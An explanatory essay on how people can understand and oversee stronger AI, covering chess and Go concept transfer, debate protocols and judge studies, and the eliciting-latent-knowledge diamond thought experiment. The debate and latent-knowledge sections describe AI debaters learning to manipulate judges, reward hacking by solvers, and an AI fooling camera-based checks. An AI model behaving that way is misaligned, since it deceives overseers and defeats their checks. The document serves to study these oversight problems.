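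Lean began as a tool for checking that software works as intended, and the mathematicians' method transfers best to software. A checker can certify that a sorting program always returns a list in order, because "in order" has an exact definition. It could also certify some properties of the bank's program, for example that two applicants with identical figures always get the same answer. Riemann's hypothesis had meant the same thing to everyone for 167 years, so writing it in Lean was a technical job. People do not agree on what makes a loan decision fair, and they would have to settle that before a checker could verify that the bank's decisions are fair.

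## Chess and Go: teaching people what a stronger machine knows

There is no proof checker for a move in Go. The result of a game shows which side played better overall, but not which moves won it or why. Programs have outplayed every human at chess since the 1990s and at Go for about ten years. Anyone can predict that such a program will win, but learning from it to play better is harder, and researchers have measured how much people learn.

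### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. AlphaGo had trained by playing millions of games against itself.

On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge. Players learn from childhood to do this only on the third or fourth line, because pressing from higher up gives the opponent too much territory underneath.

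*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the memories of two DeepMind researchers. David Silver, who was in Seoul, recalls that Go players suspected the operator of putting the stone in the wrong place. Marc Lanctot was watching from the London office, where a colleague who knew both Go and the program was explaining the moves. This one surprised the colleague, who stopped explaining, and the people in the room spent the next hour or two debating what the plan might be. So even people who had helped to build AlphaGo could not explain the move. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the stone turned out about a hundred moves later to be exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

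A post on Google's blog after the match estimated that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37. It gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which won him his only game. So a move that a human is very unlikely to play can still be within human ability. Strong players could see what move 37 did once they had seen the rest of the game. They had missed it because they had been trained not to look there.

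Silver says that players now consider the move reasonable and that it has become part of Go knowledge. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard corner openings that people had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them in favor of its own, which professionals now also study.

Explaining one famous move in hindsight is a fairly weak form of understanding, though. A player who has learned the idea should be able to use it in a position nobody has discussed.

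### Looking for ideas without names

In the most careful study of this question, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero had and humans did not, then tried to teach them to grandmasters. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, taught itself chess without seeing a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) had found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that many human chess concepts nonetheless had counterparts inside it.

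AlphaZero has a neural network that turns each position into a long list of internal numbers, and a search that uses the network to explore possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation the search preferred and compared it with one it had rated lower. They then looked for a set of weights, v, whose weighted sum of the internal numbers was at least as high at every step of the better line:

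v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t,

where z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the internal numbers t moves into the better and the worse line. Of all the weights that satisfied this, they chose those with the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero.

Suppose the network had only three internal numbers. Along the better line, the first number is 5 and then 6. Along the worse line, it is 1 and then 2. The other two numbers show no pattern, so the method would put weight on the first and ignore the rest. Geometrically, v is a direction in the space of internal numbers, and a position further along it has more of the concept. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The method assumes that the network stores concepts as straight directions, and the researchers accept that they may miss any it stores differently.

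A direction found this way may mean nothing, so each candidate had to pass two filters. One tested whether the concept was teachable. The researchers gathered other positions that fitted the same direction and used them to train a second AI that did not yet have the concept. If the training did not help it play such positions better, they dropped the concept. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

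The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and kept a concept only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every thousand candidates passed both filters.

### A queen that walks away from the attack

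The journal version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), works through one of the surviving examples. White's queen and rooks are aimed at Black's weakened king on f8, so most players would capture on h5 with a rook and try to break through to checkmate.

AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off Black's king, and the slow regrouping gives Black time to prepare. Even so, no other plan keeps White's advantage.

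Club players know about regrouping and about switching an attack from one wing to the other, but they would not think of it here, with an attack apparently under way. Schut and colleagues suggest that this is typical, because humans build up expectations about which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero, which learned without human games, makes different connections. They describe this concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

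### What four grandmasters learned

Because labels would mislead, the researchers taught the concepts by example. Four leading grandmasters, including former and current world champions, first tried a set of positions on their own. They then saw AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new positions that required the same concepts. Each score is the percentage of positions where a grandmaster found AlphaZero's idea.

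| Grandmaster | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 17 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their average score rose from 24% to about 47%. But the percentages are consistent with only 12 positions per round for three of the players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the fourth grandmaster solved just one more position than before, and the four together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

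Practice might explain some of the improvement. By the last round the players had seen many of AlphaZero's choices, and may simply have learned to distrust the obvious move. A comparison group that solved as many positions without seeing the answers would have helped separate the effect of practice from real learning, but all four players in the study were taught. Still, people at this level have been solving chess positions since childhood, so a little more practice is unlikely to take anyone from none right to five out of twelve. The players' comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans.

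The teachability filter limits the conclusion more than the small numbers do. The grandmasters saw only concepts that another learner had already picked up, so their success is little evidence about the 97.6% that failed the filter. Those failures also don't establish that some knowledge is beyond human reach. The method can find a direction that separates almost any good line from a bad one, so many of the rejected concepts are probably noise. The learner that rejected them was also a program, and a grandmaster might have learned more from some of them.

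There are other hints that strong networks depart from human ways of thinking. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy in the deeper layers responsible for its strong play. The deeper layers could contain concepts unfamiliar to humans, or familiar ones in combinations that tests for single concepts miss.

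### From a few experts to a population

Four champions are not typical learners, and a discovery that only they can use would be lost when they retire. There is evidence about many more people from Go, where Dharna and colleagues cite a finding by Shin and colleagues (2023) that human players made better decisions after superhuman programs appeared, by breaking away from traditional strategies. It is hard to tell from this how much the players understood, because a professional can memorise a program's opening moves and get better results without knowing why they work.

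Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, studied in a controlled experiment how a machine's idea spreads. They paid 1,155 people to find routes through small networks of linked nodes. Each link added or took away points, from −50 to +400, and a player had ten moves. The best strategy was to accept losses early, because only the losing links led to those worth 400. People dislike losses and rarely tried it. A person could practise on six networks in five minutes of training, while a simple learning program practised on a thousand and found the strategy.

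The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the eight starting players were machines, and everyone after that generation was human. Each newcomer saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and copied that player's moves before solving new networks alone. Newcomers knew that some players might be machines, but not which. Nine in ten of the newcomers who could learn from a machine chose one.

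One of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. The strategy survived every human generation in nine of the fifteen populations that began with machines, and died out in the other six. Only players who used it scored above 2,000. Over the four later generations, the all-human populations scored about 309 points less on average than those that began with machines (95% interval 197 to 421). The difference was about 405 points among people who could watch the machines directly and 229 in the last generation, though the final estimate is uncertain (interval 72 to 407).

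These players did more than copy. Every network was new, so repeating an old route would not have helped. When asked to describe their approach, 30 to 50% in each generation explained that they took losses on purpose. Nobody passed these descriptions on, so the idea spread only through people watching one another play, which is also how the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero.

The experiment was designed to give the machine's discovery a good chance of taking hold. The strategy can be stated in one sentence, its benefit shows up in the score within ten moves, and the people who use it are easy to identify. Brinkmann and colleagues say that for a machine's idea to take hold, it must be hard for humans to find, easy enough to learn, and visibly better. They name AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as failing the second condition so far. Biologists use its answers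 but have not gained a new intuition about how proteins fold. Retreating the queen to c1 is an intermediate case, because the benefit takes a long time to appear and nobody has summed up the idea well in a sentence.

### Engines that explain themselves

Finding those sentences has become a research problem now that language models can write fluently about chess. Fluency is a poor guide to whether an explanation is good, so Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, devised a stricter test. They showed a model four positions that arose from an engine's best move and four from a weaker one, and asked it what distinguished the two groups. The model had to write its answer as a short program, which the researchers ran on 24 new positions. Eight of these were near misses, in which the right move had been followed by a later mistake that lost the advantage.

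Most explanations failed. One model's explanation was that Black had a pawn on d6. This was true of the good positions in its examples and false of the bad ones, but it was also true of a near miss, so it could not be why Black stood better. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1% on a scale where 100% means sorting every new position correctly. Press and Golubev then had the models use 200,000 examples to collect features that were more common in winning positions, and choose explanations from those features. This raised Fable 5's score to 29.6% in chess, and from 15.9% to 31.4% in Go.

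Fifteen titled chess players compared the old and new explanations without knowing which was which. They chose the new ones 60% of the time, but the interval (48.5 to 70.9%) narrowly includes the 50% expected if they had no preference. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time, so even experts are an unreliable test of whether an explanation is good. The explanations describe winning positions, mostly in terms that players already use, such as extra material or a pair of bishops. Press and Golubev do not claim that these descriptions match the engine's own reasoning.

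*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes QUEEN, a system that connects a chess network, which produces no text, to a small language model, so that the text can draw on the network's internal numbers. QUEEN plays at an estimated rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on the same scale, but it is weaker than the chess network alone. The researchers call this loss of strength "verbalization debt".

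QUEEN is more than 600 rating points stronger than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it explains chess ideas less well. Sol, acting as the judge, gave QUEEN 2.76 out of 5 for using these ideas correctly and gave itself 3.61, partly because QUEEN sometimes describes tactics that are not on the board. Sol may have favoured its own style, and no human players rated the explanations. Still, a learner who trusted QUEEN's explanations because it plays well could pick up false ideas.

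Some explanations are roughly true but too vague to help much. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) describes LoGos, a language model that plays Go, which gave such an explanation for one of its moves. LoGos wrote that the move neutralised Black's attack and gave its own side a solid base. A human teacher would have said that the move cut Black's stones apart and punished Black for overreaching.

The most direct test is whether people play better after reading an explanation. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, gave 30 university students puzzles from the book *Chess Tactics for Kids*. An engine scored each final position by the student's chance of winning. Perfect play would have scored 0.722. Students averaged 0.437 without help, 0.513 with a description that an AI had written from the engine's analysis, and 0.531 with the book's own explanation.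 The AI's text closed about a quarter of the gap between unaided and perfect play.

Those scores come from a demanding test in which the opponent picked whichever of three good replies the student handled worst. When the opponent made the expected reply, the AI's text raised students' scores from 0.452 to 0.604, more than half of the way, and did better than the book. Readers had learned the main line but were much less sure what to do when the opponent left it, and knowing what to do then is a large part of understanding a plan. In a separate trial with AI players, one that received only the names of the relevant concepts, such as a fork or king safety, did no better than with no help. The same player came close to perfect when it received the engine's best moves as a tree covering the opponent's three strongest replies at each turn.

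Even a pruned tree like that is cumbersome to read, and it grows exponentially as it includes more replies. People can learn some of the ideas behind the machines' play, one at a time, but the grandmasters still missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves in positions chosen to illustrate ideas they had just studied. Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion whom Cui and colleagues quote, thinks players can still disagree with an engine but "have lost the ability to explain why".

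## Debate: judging answers one could not have found

People who cannot explain a machine's answer may still be able to judge it, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by trying 2, 3, 5 and so on through the primes takes 23 divisions, but confirming that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. If the two primes have 300 digits each, a computer can still multiply them instantly, but no publicly known method would let it find them from their product within a human lifetime.

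Computer scientists use two classes of problem to describe the difference between finding a solution and checking one. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in a reasonable time, however hard the solution was to find.

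### Proof by questioning

Some claims have no short solution to check, but a checker can still test them by asking questions. Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look the same to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. A friend who sees the colours will always know, but one who is bluffing will guess right half the time and has less than a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the man can be practically certain that the balls differ, though he still doesn't know what the difference looks like.

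In an interactive proof, a checker with modest computing power tests a prover's answer by asking random questions. In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir proved that a checker can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE this way, a result known as IP = PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need longer than the age of the universe. One of them is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. But the prover may need astronomical computing power, and the problem must be stated in exact mathematical form.

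Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed something similar for questions in ordinary language. Two AI systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them was more truthful and useful. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The systems would learn by debating copies of themselves, much as AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself. The proposal depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues present as something to test.

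"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each reply rebuts the one before, so the debate follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. If both debaters are strong, the path they choose is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, even a beginner can judge from the score of a single game of Go which of two professionals is probably better.

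If two debaters, Alice and Bob, play perfectly and can exchange as many statements as they need, a judge with modest computing power can settle any question in PSPACE, whereas a judge who only looks at one proposed answer is limited to NP. In a small first experiment, two programs disagreed about which handwritten digit an image showed and tried to convince a simple classifier by revealing a few pixels. With six pixels, the debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

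### A dispute over a million payments

Debate can save the judge a lot of work. Suppose a charity's ledger lists 1,048,576 payments, and Alice and Bob disagree about the total. At ten seconds a line, the judge would need about four months without sleep to add them up. Instead, the judge asks Alice and Bob for a subtotal for each half of the ledger. They agree that the first half comes to $40,100,000, so they must disagree about the second. They then divide the second half in the same way, and keep halving whichever part they disagree about.

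| Lines still in dispute | Alice's figure | Bob's figure |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,048,576 | $80,412,300 | $80,413,200 |
| Second half (524,288 lines) | $40,312,300 | $40,313,200 |
| Third quarter (262,144 lines) | $20,150,000 | $20,150,900 |
| One line, after 20 rounds | $100 | $1,000 |

The judge looks up that one payment, finds that it was $100, and rules for Alice. In each round, the judge only has to check that each debater's two halves add up to the figure that debater gave before. Bob could spread his false $900 across both halves, but then Alice could pursue either one. Doubling the length of the ledger would add only one round.

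Irving and colleagues apply the same method to a dispute over how many primes there are below some huge number, which ends with the judge testing a single number. The method could also settle a disagreement about software. A reviewer might say that a function returns the wrong value, the programmer might trace it step by step, and the argument might narrow to which version of a library is installed. The judge could look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

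The judge needs a record that neither debater can falsify. If someone had altered that record, the judge would confidently reach the wrong verdict. Irving and colleagues note, for example, that a debate over whether a coin landed heads would be useless if nobody ever revealed the coin.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Alice could trace the disagreement to one line because she knew the true total of every section of the ledger. But an honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem in 2020 while running debates between people about physics questions, and in *Debate update* they call it the obfuscated arguments problem.

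They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to code-breakers. Quick tests show that it is not prime but do not find its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. Both debaters know that at least one of these statements is false. To say which, the honest debater would have to learn something about the factors, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time, so the honest debater can only guess. The dishonest debater can then keep splitting the chosen range until the judge checks a number that almost certainly isn't a factor and sees nothing wrong.

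A judge could learn to distrust that particular argument, because factoring is famously hard. The physics arguments had no such obvious warning sign. A debater defending a false answer builds one by picking a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater asserts this claim, builds on it, and repeats the process. If ten such claims are independent, the chance that they are all true is less than one in a thousand. The argument almost certainly contains an error, but the debater doesn't know which step is wrong.

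Rejecting every long argument would not help, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about physics, and each already had more than 20 or 30 claims. If a conclusion needs 30 independent claims to hold and the judge is 96% sure of each, the judge should be only about 29% sure of the conclusion. At 99% each, that figure rises to 74%. So an honest debater needs the judge to be almost certain about every small step, which is hard for someone outside the field.

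Barnes and Christiano attribute the problem to how experts know things. Experts are often right to be 90% confident in an answer even when they could not write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. They rely on concepts and instincts learned from many examples. AlphaZero's preference for retreating the queen to c1 is knowledge of this kind. A debater with such instincts would have to justify them to the judge or argue without them. Without them, the debater may be no better than anyone else at finding the flaw in a long argument.

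### Asking for odds

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a form of debate in which the honest debater no longer needs practically unlimited computing power. But the debaters must write out the full argument, including every detail a critic might question. This gives up the main advantage of the ledger debate, where nobody had to read more than one line.

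*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debate but changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now says how likely each is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks one of his estimates for the next round and says whether it is too high or too low. If she gets the direction right, she earns a reward in proportion to how wrong he was. A human judges the final claim.

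Suppose Alice breaks a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she breaks that part down in the same way, he will be off by about one point in the next round. Alice gains almost nothing, and Bob does well just by being honest about his uncertainty.

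The guarantee that an honest Alice can win requires that she can correctly answer every smaller question her argument leads to, and that her argument is stable. Stability means that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. More precisely, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong.

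If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4 for this claim. For a chain of 30 steps that must all hold, ρ is 30. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the argument is split. With three splits, that minimum is 1/256 for the drug claim and 1/810,000 for the chain. A reward that small would probably be very hard to detect in training.

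Debate can't establish some true claims, because it rejects any claim whose available arguments are all unstable. This is a sensible way to fail, since a dishonest Alice should not win with an unstable argument either. A proof checker is better suited to long mathematical proofs, because every step in them must hold. Bob's workload also grows exponentially with the number of parts, so Alice can use only a few at each level. An earlier preprint's definition of stability caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed it.

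### How well judges do

These theorems assume that the judge answers the last small question correctly. Experiments have tested how real judges behave. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be true or false. Some also measure how well the judge does alone.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier results. The first studies found that short debates about difficult reading passages didn't help judges. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. In this setup, debate helped both human judges and weaker AI judges, and it worked better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

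That experiment gave debate an easy advantage, because the debaters could supply facts the judge had no other way to learn. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared debate with having the judge answer directly, without help from a stronger model. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate was not consistently better than having the judge answer alone.

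In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how a judge's success depends on the gap in ability between judge and debaters. They had many AI models debate and judge questions about common misconceptions, then fitted lines to the results. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the scale chess players use, on which a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. Their fit predicts that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time when the debaters are 400 points above the judge, and that the figure approaches 50%, the same as tossing a coin, as the gap grows. More encouragingly, stronger debaters were hardly any better at fooling judges, while more capable judges did noticeably better. On another set of questions, however, even the judges' ability made little difference.

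People may judge debates differently from AI judges, and newer studies have tested people on subjects where they already had opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. After a debate, people were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% for AI judges told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs.

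Carro and colleagues used ten less familiar subjects, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft, and collected 507 human judgments. About half the participants began with a false belief about their subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific point, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although participants became more confident.

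The improvement is real, but people still did only a little better than guessing between two possible answers. The percentages fit 38 of 92 people being right before the debate and 53 afterwards. The debate group finished nine percentage points ahead of the consultancy group, but with groups this small, that difference could easily be chance. Many of the debate group's gains may have come from people giving up a mistaken belief, which is useful but doesn't make them reliable judges.

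Carro and colleagues also combined several judges' answers after a debate, giving more weight to confident judges, and the groups were right 65.3% of the time. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy. More confident judges tended to be more accurate, but one in four of those who were at least 85% confident was wrong.

AI judges gained less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop was not statistically significant. In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, a judge that held a correct minority view was more likely to give in than one that held a false one. Adding copies did not help. Panels of different models did better, perhaps because their members did not all make the same mistakes.

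Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and much less when they have to revise a belief. They also cite Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), who found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. So debate needs a gap in ability to be useful, but Engels and colleagues found that too large a gap leaves the judge guessing.

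### Learning to persuade the judge

In most of these experiments, the debaters had not trained against their judges. Training an AI on people's approval rewards the answers people approve of, which may not be the true ones. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed that such training can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to people.

Debate was supposed to help here, because an opponent could expose the trick. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had AI debaters argue about who was guilty in detective stories with known culprits. In some versions, they rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, using jargon, padding, logical fallacies or a strong first impression, and left the other side's speeches unchanged.

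Across 369 participants, the rewriting moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side accused the real culprit or an innocent suspect. All four techniques seemed to work about equally well, but the study was too small to confirm the effect of any one of them. Liu and colleagues kept only speeches that swayed at least one AI judge, so typical padding might have less effect. On the other hand, nobody had trained the debaters on thousands of human verdicts, and a system trained that way could well find stronger techniques.

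Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained debaters with a weaker AI model as the judge. A solver answered a mathematics problem, a critic attacked the solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers kept the correct answers out of this training, so they could use them to check whether the judge was being fooled.

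Without a critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose as its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The more important gain is that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a developer could not tell when to stop training on a task where nobody knows the right answers.

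The critic also needed a word limit. In early runs without one, it wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though they accept that some real flaws take longer to explain. They expect debate training to produce this kind of manipulation unless developers restrict the players. In another 2026 experiment they describe, the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to deceive the judge with spurious objections. The length problem was easy to notice because the subject was mathematics and the researchers had an answer key, but a subtler trick in a field without one might go unnoticed.

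### The person at the end of the debate

However far a debate narrows a dispute, someone has to decide the last point. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, is studying the people who make that decision. In its 2026 paper *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that people's judgments matter at every stage of training and supervising AI, yet researchers have barely studied how reliable those judgments are. They identify five weak points: bias, disagreement over values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and lack of expertise.

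Debate mainly helps with judges' limited attention and expertise, by giving them less to read and a simpler question to answer. It can reduce some biases, as with the participants who gave up a false belief, but Liu and colleagues showed that it can exploit others. Random errors are fairly harmless because they average out over many verdicts. But if most judges make the same mistake, a debater can learn to steer every argument towards it, and adding more judges will not correct it.

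*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of people checking an AI that was usually right, and reports that it was difficult to give them ordinary assistance that helped much. A judge who knows that the AI is usually right has good reason to agree with it, and so may miss the cases where it is wrong.

### Questions that don't come apart

As the ledger example shows, a judge can settle many disputes without understanding the subject, as long as an honest debater can find the disputed line and the judge can look it up. With the refused loan, two debaters could narrow a dispute over the bank's default rate to one customer's record, but they could not do the same for a dispute over whether the bank ought to lend this way. Debate could bring out who would gain and who would lose, and it might expose a false claim about either. But two judges who agreed on every fact could still reach different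 verdicts, and no line in the ledger would show which of them was wrong.

The holiday debate avoided this difficulty because the judge was assumed to be able to compare any two destinations. Someone who prefers glaciers to beaches should choose Alaska, and a skilled debater cannot make that choice mistaken. Judgments of taste are also hard to break into smaller ones. A critic who compared two poems line by line and added up the results could easily prefer the worse poem, because the effect of a line depends on the lines around it. A debater could still point out something a reader had missed, but the reader would have to reread the whole poem to decide whether it mattered.

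Predictions about the distant future look more promising because they are at least true or false, but the judge still needs a way to check them. Irving and colleagues explain how to settle a dispute over a long simulation in the same way as the ledger dispute. Alice states what things will look like at the midpoint and at the end, Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat this until they disagree about one step. The judge must then be able to check that step by applying a fixed rule with no element of chance. Nobody has such a rule for what a new technology will do to family life over fifty years. The debaters might narrow their disagreement to what parents will want in the thirtieth year, but the judge would still have no way to check who was right.

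Many questions about AI safety have the same problem. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues use "fuzzy tasks" to mean work that has no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. One example is an overall assessment of whether an AI system is safe to release. It may rest on dozens of tests, and if many of them share a hidden assumption, they provide much less evidence than their number suggests. Debaters could examine each test separately and find nothing wrong with it. The judge would still have to decide how much the tests prove together, and the paper warns that debate has no good method for combining such evidence.

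## The guarded diamond: finding out what an AI knows about results we cannot check

The judge in the ledger dispute could settle it by looking up one payment, because neither debater could alter the ledger. But an AI that acts in the world might alter the record people use to check it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) builds a thought experiment around this danger. It was written for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group.

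### A diamond on camera

A diamond sits in a building full of sensors and machinery. Its owner can watch it through a camera but cannot work the machinery well enough to stop skilled thieves, so an AI operates it instead. Part of the AI is a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. The AI runs the predictor on many sequences and carries out the one whose forecast footage people would rate best.

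The owner can follow simple plans, such as shutting a door on a thief, but not the intricate ones that stop the cleverest thieves. The owner can still see a diamond on its pedestal in the predicted footage, but the footage would look the same if the plan swapped the diamond for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI chooses plans by how the footage looks, so it doesn't rule out plans like these.

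More cameras would help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, because a more capable planner might fool every camera at once. The owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it.

They would rather ask the AI. A predictor that correctly forecasts the footage from a covered lens must somehow register that the lens is covered. This is latent knowledge, information about the world that a model represents internally, whether or not it reports it. If the AI honestly answered "no" to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", the owner could reject a plan without ever understanding how the theft worked.

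### What is true and what people would believe

A developer could attach a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in plain language. People would train it on scenes simple enough for them to know what happened, then hope its answers stayed honest for scenes they could not follow.

Two very different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator finds whatever the predictor uses to keep track of the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator takes only the actions and the footage, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer. Here is how each would answer when asked whether the diamond is still there:

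| Scene | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A door shuts before the thief gets in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No |
| The thief tapes a crooked photograph over the lens | No | No | No |
| The thief leaves a perfect fake | No | No | Yes |

The translator and the simulator give different answers only when the fake is perfect, and developers cannot use that scene for training unless somebody knows the right answer. If such a scene gets into the training data and fools the person labelling it, training penalizes the translator for its correct answer and rewards the simulator. An owner who ended up with the simulator would be no better off than before, because the AI could still win approval for any plan that fooled people.

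### Repairs and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works however the network reasons. They look for one by playing a game between a builder, who proposes a method, and a breaker, who wins by describing one possible network on which the method would fail.

The builder might have a trusted operator run the vault and try to fool an observer. The operator knows what really happened, so the training can include scenes that would deceive the observer. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copied the observer would be marked wrong. But the breaker can describe a reporter that imitates a tireless observer who checks all hundred. This reporter would get every training scene right and still miss an attack that exploits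 a property of transistors no human knows about.

So the builder tries to teach people what they are missing. AI assistants could run experiments and explain the results until human operators knew about the transistors too. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that debate or a similar method would keep the assistants honest. The breaker replies that a network may pick up knowledge from data with far fewer resources than anyone would need to turn it into science, so people on a realistic budget might never catch up. For example, a program that explained why a protein folds as it does might cost far more to train than AlphaFold, which predicts the shape. A safe method that costs much more than the unsafe one is of little use, because somebody will probably build the unsafe one.

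Developers could also penalise complexity during training, to make the simulator harder to learn. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while the translator is more like a dictionary. The penalty might work with a small predictor. But if the predictor tracks atoms, the dictionary needs a long entry for "a person in the room", and the entry grows as the predictor becomes more detailed. The model of human thinking stays the same size, so the simulator eventually becomes the simpler of the two.

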